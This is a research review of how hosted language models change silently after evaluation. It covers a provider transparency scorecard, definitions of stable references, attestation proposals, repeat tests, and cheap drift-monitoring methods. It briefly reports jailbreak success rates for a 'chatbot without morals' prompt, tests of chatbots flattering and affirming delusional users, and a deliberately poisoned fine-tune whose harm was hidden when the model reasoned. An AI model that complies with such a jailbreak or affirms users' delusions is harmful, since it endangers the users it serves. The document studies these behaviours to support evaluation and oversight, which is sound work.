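Abraham and Bucknall built their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much an outsider can learn about such changes. In August 2026 they published results for nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts: Bedrock, Azure, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

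One rater answered 29 questions about each of the nine providers. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, the link between safety evaluations and served versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Each yes-or-no question is worth up to one point and each numeric question, such as the length of notice, is worth up to three, for a maximum total of 37. Four separate questions apply to hosts.

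The two researchers set the scoring rules before they started. They supported each score with a source, an access date and a verbatim passage, in more than 270 entries. Where a provider's documents had changed, they consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. The second author then checked whether each passage justified its score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample.

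| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Exposes versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Permits benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
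| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider trace an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot runs | 0 of 7 |

The last row leaves out Cohere and AI21, because the researchers counted only providers with both an API and a comparable consumer chatbot.

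Total scores ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4, but the individual rows matter more than the totals. Most providers publish safety results. The counts near the bottom of the table are low because providers leave out the information that would connect those results to a system people can use, not because they don't test.

Anthropic is the only provider that names the evaluated snapshot, and it gets only partial credit because some figures in the Opus 4.7 card come from other internal checkpoints. The gap shown in the chatbot row affects more people. Someone who reads a safety score for "Claude" or "GPT-5" and then opens the chat site cannot find out from the provider which snapshot they are using.

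Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall score six of nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere forbids it outright. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, prohibit using the service to build competing products, which the researchers argue could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The count of six therefore depends on a strict reading of the terms. That reading is plausible, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a similar clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

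### Trying to check GPT-5

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their worked example because OpenAI documented it more thoroughly than most developers document their models. For each category of harmful request, the forty-page system card reports the share of replies that graders judged not unsafe. An auditor might want to know whether one of those figures holds for the GPT-5 that customers are using.

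1. The auditor looks up which model earned the score. OpenAI's card attributes its scores to variants such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for product lines.
2. The auditor looks for those models in the API and finds a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's card does not say which variant, if either, it corresponds to.
3. The auditor queries the snapshot anyway. The response comes back with a model name attached, but OpenAI supplies that name, and nothing in the response proves which weights, system prompt or classifiers produced it.
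4. The auditor checks which rules the model was supposed to follow. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so they do not show which revision was in force for the evaluated system.
5. The auditor considers rerunning the full test and finds that OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems.

For the second step, an auditor could make a reasonable guess, because OpenAI's retirement list contains only one dated snapshot of the full-size GPT-5, alongside separate mini, nano and pro versions. The third step has no such workaround. From 11 December 2026, when OpenAI shuts the snapshot down, most auditors will not be able to get even that far.

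### What the scorecard can support

A zero on the scorecard means the researchers found no public evidence of a practice. Abraham and Bucknall say it does not indicate misconduct.

One person did the scoring, and auditing the evidence is a weaker check than having a second person score from scratch. At least one figure is inconsistent. The number of providers that document changes in the behavior of existing versions is four in the text but three of nine in the score beside it. Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study, so its low total partly reflects what the researchers could not inspect.

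The zero for tracing a response to its evaluation also depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. In their scoring notes, the researchers ask only whether an outsider can use public information to connect a model in the API to a published evaluation. Anthropic comes close to meeting that for Opus 4.7, since it gives the model a fixed name and states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. In their discussion of the results, the researchers ask for a way to verify that the served system is identical to the evaluated one. No provider offers that, so the zero looks secure on the strict reading, but it would be an overstatement to say that no provider discloses which model it tested.

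The host scores barely distinguish the companies. Six of the seven got three points out of four, including Replicate, which offers the strongest identifiers. The scorecard also goes out of date. The researchers read most of the providers' documents in spring 2026, before Google rerouted its numbered Flash models.

### Stable references and bound claims

In May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis proposed a definition that makes these failures comparable. They call a reference stable if the same name leads to the same system whenever anyone uses it within a stated range of circumstances. They call a safety claim bound if it relies on a stable reference and the system can still be reached.

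In symbols, let *i* be an identifier such as a model name, and *S* the set of possible system configurations, each including weights, prompts, filters, software and hardware. A resolution *r* is whatever mechanism turns the identifier into a configuration, and it returns ⊥ if the identifier leads nowhere. The context *C* is the range of circumstances in which people want to use the claim, such as a period of time, a region or a group of users, and *c* is a single observation within it. Then

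stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds if there is one *s* in *S* ∪ {⊥} such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*,

and a claim φ about the system called *i* is

bound in *C* if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

The second condition is needed because a retired name is stable. From the day of its retirement, claude-opus-4-1 returns ⊥ to everyone who requests it on Anthropic's API. It never returns a different system, but no one can use it to reach the one Anthropic tested. By contrast, *r* began to return a different *s* when Google rerouted gemini-3.7-flash, so that reference is unstable over any period that includes 8 October.

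The stability of a model name depends on context, including the period and the providers considered. The alias deepseek-chat may be stable for one afternoon, long enough for a researcher to run all of a study's comparisons, but it is unstable over nineteen months. The name gpt-oss-120b could be stable on Together AI but unstable across Together AI and Groq. Evaluators could therefore state the context in which a published result should hold. Most system cards leave readers to assume that it holds everywhere until further notice.

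The definition is vague about what counts as the "same" configuration. If "same" is taken literally, replacing one server with another creates a new configuration, and almost no hosted model has a stable name for more than a few hours. Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they do not specify how large a difference has to be. Even if they did, an outsider who cannot see the configuration could hardly apply the threshold.

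### Content hashes and hardware attestation

Software engineers solved a simpler version of this problem long ago with content hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different string. Replicate identifies each model deployment by a hash and, according to Abraham and Bucknall, keeps older versions available under their hashes. An evaluator can record the hash with the test result and use it a year later to get a bit-for-bit identical deployment.

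Neither researcher estimates the cost of this, but the main expense is that the host has to keep old versions ready to run. Anthropic gives capacity as its reason for retiring models. The guarantee also covers only what was hashed. If a provider hashed the weights alone, it could revise a classifier or system prompt without changing the identifier, but if it hashed everything, each small fix to a filter would create a new one. Outsiders can recompute the hash of an open-weight model from the published files, but with a closed model they have to trust the provider that the hash belongs to the system answering them.

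Hardware attestation is meant to remove most of that trust. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a design that would work roughly as follows.

1. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware that protects its contents from tampering. At start-up the provider commits to particular weights and a particular serving configuration.
2. The hardware produces an attestation report, which ties a cryptographic signing key to exactly that software and hardware.
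3. The environment signs every response with the key.
4. An auditor who kept the report from the day of the evaluation compares it with the report behind a response today. If they match, the same configuration produced both.

The auditor never needs to see the weights, so the provider's trade secrets are safe. In a more ambitious variant, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that it used the model with a given hash and reveals nothing else about the model. Cryptographers are still working to make such proofs practical.

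Ristea and Mavroudis give only a general description of what attestation requires: suitable hardware, a large engineering effort, and a system for managing the keys, which does not yet exist for AI services at commercial scale. The provider also has to set up the environment honestly, and it can defeat the check if it controls the whole attestation system. Because the provider has to agree to take part, attestation can't help a researcher studying a provider that declines. That researcher can only infer changes from the model's answers, which gives probabilities instead of proof.

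Attestation would also produce frequent mismatches, because providers patch their serving software often. A matching report shows that the system is the one the auditor tested, but a mismatch could mean either new weights or a routine software patch. Providers could make mismatches easier to interpret by committing separately to the weights, the system prompt and the classifiers. An auditor who saw that only the classifiers had changed could then repeat only the safeguard tests.

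## Repeat tests: the same model queried at different dates

Outsiders who suspect that a provider has changed a model rarely have a hash or attestation report to compare, so they can only ask the model the same questions again and see whether the answers differ.

In the best-known test of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). The March 2023 version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. In a revision of the paper, which used a different set of numbers, the scores were 84.0% and 51.1%.

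### What the prime numbers measured

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI Snake Oil, 2023) identified a flaw in the original test, which was that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. On such a test, a model with no arithmetic ability scores 100% or 0% depending on which answer it favors, so a change in the default answer looked like a loss of ability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the drop disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers.

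For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues used a balanced test set, on which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The June version scored 51.1%, close to that, but the March version scored 84.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' view that both versions were only guessing.

In the revised paper, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1. Without further instructions, the March version got 27.0% right and the June version 32.0%. When told to reason step by step, the March version rose to 83.6% and the June version only to 35.2%. The June version seems to have largely stopped following that instruction, so a different prompt might have restored the lost accuracy.

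On the coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%.

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability (what a model can do) and behavior (what it does when given a particular prompt). In a test for dangerous capabilities, a drop like GPT-4's may only mean that the old elicitation method no longer works. A test of how often a model refuses harmful requests is meant to measure behavior, so a change in behavior is a real change in the result.

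Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, both of which OpenAI offered through its API at the time, so the study also did not show that an unchanged model had drifted. Only customers who used an alias, rather than pinning the March snapshot, would have experienced the differences as behavior drift. In *ChatLog* (2023), researchers instead put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT every month, and some every day, to catch changes between named versions as well.

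### How often a model disagrees with itself

Language models usually generate words partly at random, so two runs of an unchanged model will differ. To tell drift from this noise, a researcher can run the same test twice on the same day and measure how often the two sets of answers differ.

Chen and colleagues did this for one of their tasks, a set of 1,506 questions from opinion polls. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When the researchers ran the March version twice, it disagreed with itself on 2.8% of questions, and the June version did so on 7.0%. If *D*(*a*, *b*) is the share of answers that differ between run *a* and run *b*, a rough measure of the change beyond noise is

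*D*(March, June) − ½ [*D*(March, March) + *D*(June, June)] = 27 − ½ (2.8 + 7.0) ≈ 22 percentage points.

This control is needed even at temperature zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero, up to 30 times each. Distinct answers averaged 24% of runs, or about seven in 30. A small Llama model run locally with a fixed random seed averaged 9%, or about three in 30. Nicholson counted any change of wording as a new answer, so these figures overstate how often the meaning changed.

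Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes the same-day repeat a formal requirement, which he calls a null test. If a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, researchers without a null test can't tell whether two runs of an unchanged model would have differed by as much. When a study finds no change, readers need to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan describes the self-disagreement figures from Chen and colleagues as the closest published counterpart to his test, and says that none of the studies of deployed models he reviewed gives the smallest change it could detect.

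Kaplan tested the method on two small open-weight models. It showed no difference between two samples of the same model and reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model, not from the AI judge that graded its answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Kaplan also found that an average over all his questions could hide drift, because the changes were concentrated in a few kinds of behavior, such as compliance with harmful requests.

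In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day between 13 September and 12 October 2026. He used the companies' chat sites, where users cannot pin a model snapshot. Scores from two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude and Gemini models and by 0.55 for Mistral's.

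Runs on consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev had shuffled the list of actions each day and kept the same order for both runs within a day. Because the jump appeared in every model, he attributes it mainly to the new order rather than to overnight drift. He could recognize this effect of his procedure only because he had the same-day figures. Over the next 24 days the gap grew by no more than 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot, whose scores changed abruptly when the company moved his account to a new version of its service.

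He also found two temporary changes under Claude names. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that its training data ended in August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were about 16% longer. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores. It scored 8% of the actions zero at one effort setting and 14% at another, compared with the usual 0.2% to 2.5%. Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, which makes a chance pattern look more significant than it is. But 11 of his 12 measures still differed significantly when he compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all the days from then on.

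The Opus 5 episode shows how much the result of a before-and-after test depends on its dates. A researcher who tested the model on 14 and 22 September would have found no change, while one who started on 16 September would have reported that its judgments had become more decided. Detecting such an episode requires frequent testing, such as continuous monitoring of endpoints.

### Repeats under a pinned name

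When a repeat test of a model under the same name gives a different result, the cause may be sampling noise, the researchers' own code, a change in the serving layer or new weights. A same-day repeat measures only the noise. Researchers can check their code by running it on other models at both dates, ideally including an open-weight model on their own hardware, because that model stays the same unless they change it. They usually cannot tell a change in the serving layer from new weights, because they see both only through the model's answers.

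Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found by accident that the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 answered the same prompt differently nine days apart. He was repeating an older experiment with a prompt that described a trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves five people but kills one, and asked "Should I pull the lever?", with only yes or no allowed as an answer. On 5 March 2026 the model answered yes in 30.3% of 1,000 requests. On 14 March, when he used the prompt as the baseline for another experiment, it answered yes in 14% of 100 requests.

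Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. If the rate of yes answers had still been 30.3%, the chance of 14 or fewer in 100 independent requests would have been below one in a thousand. Himmelreich also says the rates were stable within each session, but he gives no figures.

A general fault in his code is also unlikely, because other models' responses hardly changed between the two dates. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, refused a related question about pushing a person off a footbridge 89% of the time in the first session and 86% in the second. A fault could still have affected only the GPT-4o requests.

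The remaining possible causes are changes to the serving layer and to the weights. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters or another part of the serving layer, and the rise in refusals is consistent with this. Outright refusals made up 1.7% of replies in the original experiment, which used the same snapshot, but 13.7% in his test on 5 March and 21% on 14 March. However, retrained weights could also produce more refusals, and the unchanged model name in OpenAI's responses doesn't rule out retraining.

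OpenAI also returns a configuration label, system_fingerprint, with each response. Himmelreich did not save the labels, and he advises other researchers to save them. A different label on 14 March would have supported his explanation but not proved it, since the label often changes even for models with dated names.

The evidence for a change is weaker in a study that used the same GPT-4o snapshot as a judge. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, built a program that answers questions with one of 11 prompting strategies. GPT-4o judges whether each answer is better than one written with a standard strategy, and the program then uses winning strategies more often. Liu wanted to know whether training on one type of task, *A*, affects the strategies that the program later prefers on another, *B*. He measured this by

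γ = ‖*w*(*A* then *B*) − *w*(*B*)‖ / ‖*w*(*B*)‖,

where *w*(*B*) lists the weights of the strategies after training on *B* alone, and *w*(*A* then *B*) lists them after training on *A* and then on *B*. If γ is 0, the earlier training made no difference. In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.18, with a lowest value of 0.74. In June, all eight runs gave exactly 0.

Liu concludes that OpenAI silently updated the model. Noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but a fault in the program or the connection could. The program picks strategies at random, so two separate training runs should almost never end with identical weights. All eight runs gave exact zeros, which suggests that the weights did not move at all, as would happen if the program had failed to read GPT-4o's verdicts. Elsewhere in the study, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result in which all strategies had equal weight, calling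 it a data artifact.

Another reason to doubt that OpenAI changed the model is that Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a third party that forwards requests, and could not check which model the proxy used. On 27 June he tried a different route, and γ was back at 0.99. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to undo the change within weeks. Liu describes the 27 June test as a replication on the official API, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that he did not attempt one. His results show that a measurement can stop being reproducible within a month, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI changed anything.

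Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports a change in a pinned Claude 4.6 model. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeated trials, and it did so in every later trial. It also began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas. Random variation would not normally produce a rise from 59% to 100%. A different setting in Huang's requests could have made the model reason every time, but that would not readily explain the new refusals. Anthropic could have caused both changes without changing the model's weights, by altering how the service decides when to reason and by adding or adjusting a filter. It could also have changed the weights, despite the pinned name.

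Huang also found a good deal of stability. He sent exactly the same prompts to three other models on two occasions. After four weeks, 97.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were the same, and after two weeks 98.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were. For GPT-5.6 Luna the figure was only 85.6% after three to 14 days, but this does not have to mean that the model changed. If a model gives its preferred answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, two independent runs agree with probability

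*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An unchanged model with *p* = 0.92 on every question would agree with itself about 85% of the time. A same-day repeat of Luna would show whether its answers vary that much. The two Claude results matter for judging how common drift is, because researchers are more likely to write up a surprising repeat than one that showed no change.

### Changes in safety behavior

Most of these repeats tested something other than safety. Vasilyev measured political judgments, and Liu measured a judge's preferences between answers. The refusals that Himmelreich and Huang saw may come from safety filters, but the models were refusing to answer moral dilemmas. Their results suggest a change in when the models refuse, but do not show whether the models had become more or less likely to help someone build a weapon.

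In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) directly tested how safely a chatbot treats a user who is sliding into delusion. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, each beginning with one of 14 messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Graders checked every reply for four desirable behaviors, including disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help, and four undesirable ones, including flattery and treating a delusion as true. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the totals per turn.

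The researchers ran their API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with earlier ones from SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied their opening messages and much of their software. SpiralBench's developer had tested the same two aliases in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 launched. Under the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, undesirable behavior outweighed desirable behavior by about ten to one in August, while desirable behavior led by a similar factor in October.

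Kirgis and colleagues did not run a same-day repeat, and 14 conversations at each date is a small sample, but chance would rarely reverse a tenfold difference. Different people ran the two tests, so their software could have differed. However, GPT-4o was in both tests under its own alias and scored about the same each time. A difference in how Kimi K2 played the user, or in how the grading model scored replies, should have shifted GPT-4o's results too. Something could still have affected only the requests to GPT-5, which in October went through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to model providers.

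OpenAI had most likely pointed the alias to a new snapshot, though it could also have changed the serving layer. The researchers conclude that testing models for safety is "practically for naught", since the deployed system can be different the next day. That goes further than their evidence, because the GPT-4o alias gave about the same result after two months. GPT-5 had also become less harmful, so anyone who relied on the August result in October would have thought it more harmful than it was.

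The October result also does not exactly match what ChatGPT users experienced. When research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues typed the same kind of conversation into the ChatGPT site, GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse than over the API. GPT-4o showed a larger difference in the opposite direction, with nearly twice as much undesirable behavior over the API as on the site.

Chen and colleagues also ran a safety test in 2023, which attracted less attention than their prime-number test. They wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled all the replies by hand.

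| Model | Prompt | Answered, March 2023 | Answered, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | With jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | With jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak asked the model to play a chatbot without morals. GPT-4's safeguards clearly became stricter between the two snapshots, so a March measurement of its resistance to this jailbreak would have been badly wrong for the June snapshot, released three months later. For GPT-3.5, the differences are only six and four questions out of 100, and the researchers report no repeat of this test on the same version, so the differences could be noise. As with the primes, the comparison is between two versions that users could request separately.

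A change that seems unrelated to safety can also affect a safety score. In one experiment, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

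Kaplan induced this drift on purpose, and nobody has shown that a large commercial model would behave the same way. But if a provider makes a model reason more often, as seems to have happened with the Claude model that Huang tested, its safety score could improve even if its weights stay the same. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. To compare results across dates, a tester also needs to record whether the model actually reasoned in each trial, since the model Huang tested reasoned in only 59% of its June trials.

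## Continuous monitoring: how often served models change

Catching a change that lasts only a few days, like the one Vasilyev saw in Claude Opus 5, takes frequent tests, which get expensive if each one is a full benchmark. The DailyBench project ran five models through a set of benchmark questions four times a day, at a cost of $5 a day, and its developer gave up after 40 days.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made the test small enough that a year of hourly checks cost 14 cents. They ran it on 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) and found a suspected change about once every 14 months per endpoint. OpenAI and Anthropic replace their leading models much more often, about every ten weeks. But the rate of suspected changes differs widely between providers, and the method cannot detect most changes in safeguards.

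### One letter in, one token out

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then samples a token using those probabilities. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the chosen token. A small change to the model shifts these numbers, even though the reply may well read the same, so log-probability tracking compares them between two periods to detect such changes.

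1. The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.
2. It records the log probabilities that come back, which cover the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, depending on the provider.
3. It repeats the request *N* times in each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher.
4. It averages each token's log probability over each period and measures how far apart the two sets of averages are.
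5. It pools all 2*N* replies, shuffles them into two random groups and measures the distance again, many times over.

The distance in step 4 is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the first and second periods. An *S* of 0.1 means that the probabilities typically rose or fell by about 10%, and an *S* of 1 that they changed by a factor of about 2.7.

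Step 5 is a permutation test. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which period a reply came from, so the real *S* should be similar to the values from the shuffles. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the real one. A very small *p*-value is evidence that the model changed.

The monitor has to average because the log probabilities of an unchanged model vary from one request to the next. The method reads these probabilities directly, so random token sampling doesn't cause the variation. Providers process different customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, describes varying batch size as the largest source of the variation. Batch size affects how the hardware splits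 up long sums, and because computers round as they add, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Successive requests may also run on different chips.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how much server traffic alone can change a model's output. They ran an open-weight model on a dedicated server and had it rank the same sets of ten candidate solutions several times. Two runs differed on 1.3% of the rankings when the server was quiet, and on 10.8% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The weights did not change, and the serving software was in a mode designed to remove the effect of batch size.

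### Sensitivity and price

To find out how small a change log-probability tracking can detect, Chauvin and colleagues altered five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in 58 ways each. They did this by training the models further, removing weights or adding random noise, in steps from barely perceptible to drastic. They then compared the method with two alternatives. The first compares accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark, and the second compares the text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

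| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of reply texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for the original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so across the whole benchmark those two methods differ most clearly in price. Log-probability tracking also did better on very small changes. It scored 0.9 when the researchers removed only about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions reached that score only when one in sixteen was removed, and the text comparison only when half were.

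Chauvin and colleagues also report detecting a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less.

### 37 suspected changes

Between June and December 2025 the researchers monitored endpoints at ten providers. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies from an endpoint with the previous 24. They had no record of the providers' changes to check their alarms against, so they set a strict threshold, counting a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

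| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
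| All ten | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Their published weights stay fixed, but each host decides how to run them. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample. If Azure's four endpoints all served closed models, as OpenAI's and xAI's did, closed-model endpoints averaged about 0.3 changes a year (3 in 11.3 endpoint-years) and open-weight endpoints about 1.1 (34 in 31.5).

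Monitoring found no changes on OpenAI's API, which is unlikely to be luck. At the overall rate, 6.9 endpoint-years would have produced about six changes, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 0.3%. Azure also hosts OpenAI's models, and its GPT-4o showed a change during months when the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on OpenAI's API showed none. A safety result from OpenAI's API could therefore have gone out of date for Azure's customers before it did for OpenAI's.

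Because the threshold is strict, the 0.86 figure includes only large shifts. The method was sensitive to small changes when tested on altered models, but the figure does not have that sensitivity, so a provider could have retrained a model lightly without *S* reaching 1.0. However, *S* gives rare and likely tokens equal weight, so a large value does not necessarily mean that users saw different text.

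### The chance that an endpoint is unchanged

Suppose that changes arrive independently, at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that an endpoint goes *t* days without one is then

*P*(no change in *t* days) = e^(−λ*t*/365).

At 0.86 changes a year, the formula gives an 81% chance that an endpoint is unchanged after 90 days and a 65% chance after 180. At Fireworks' rate of 2.2, the 90-day figure is 58%. For OpenAI, which had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, the formula gives 100%. That is too high, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.43 a year, which would put the 90-day figure at 90%.

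Claude Fable 5.1 was the newest model for 69 days. At the average rate of large changes, a model has an 85% chance of going that long without one. The chance falls to 37% over the 424 days between Claude Opus 4.5's release and its retirement. An evaluation result is therefore more likely to stay valid until a model's successor arrives than until the model is retired.

These percentages are only a rough guide. They are based on just 37 changes, so chance variation alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2. The researchers watched each endpoint for 83 days on average, so the figures for 180 and 424 days extrapolate well beyond the typical observation period. The changes were also not all independent. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, which suggests that the provider changed both at once.

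The sample represents frontier models poorly. Log-probability tracking works only if the provider returns log probabilities, and just 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten providers, so applying the average to a Claude model, as in the example above, is a guess.

At some hosts, a model's replies vary so often that it makes little sense to count separate changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In November 2025 it tracked one open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905, at several hosts. It detected no change at Moonshot, the model's developer, but at DeepInfra nearly every new set of replies differed enough to set off an alarm. DeepInfra may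 have been spreading requests over a shifting mix of machines. If so, an evaluation there would have measured an average over that mix.

### Detecting changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for log probabilities. Its method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

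Let *d* be the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens, and *T* the temperature. If no other token is in contention, the model picks the first with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

When the two tokens are tied, *d* is 0 and *p* is one half at any temperature. Suppose a tiny update raises *d* to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, *p* moves only from 50% to 51%, and a monitor would need thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, *p* jumps to 99%, so a handful of replies is enough. For an ordinary prompt with one clear favorite, lowering the temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model gives the same token before and after it. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change goes to infinity if the top tokens are tied and to zero if they are not.

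Rounding and variation between batches make exact ties common enough to find, though in theory they should be extremely rare. B3IT sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each and measures how far the answers have moved from the reference. On altered open-weight models, B3IT scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost.

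Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 73% to 78% of the endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They had earlier monitored a smaller set of 53 endpoints, checking them daily for 23 days. Eight of those endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days.

Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate from log-probability tracking. But with so few changes, the true rate could be from about 1 to almost 5. The two studies also used different thresholds and mostly different endpoints, so they do not show that changes became more frequent between 2025 and 2026.

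A public record confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together AI listed the switch in its changelog, but *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* points out that anyone who had built on the old model and missed the notice was now using another one.

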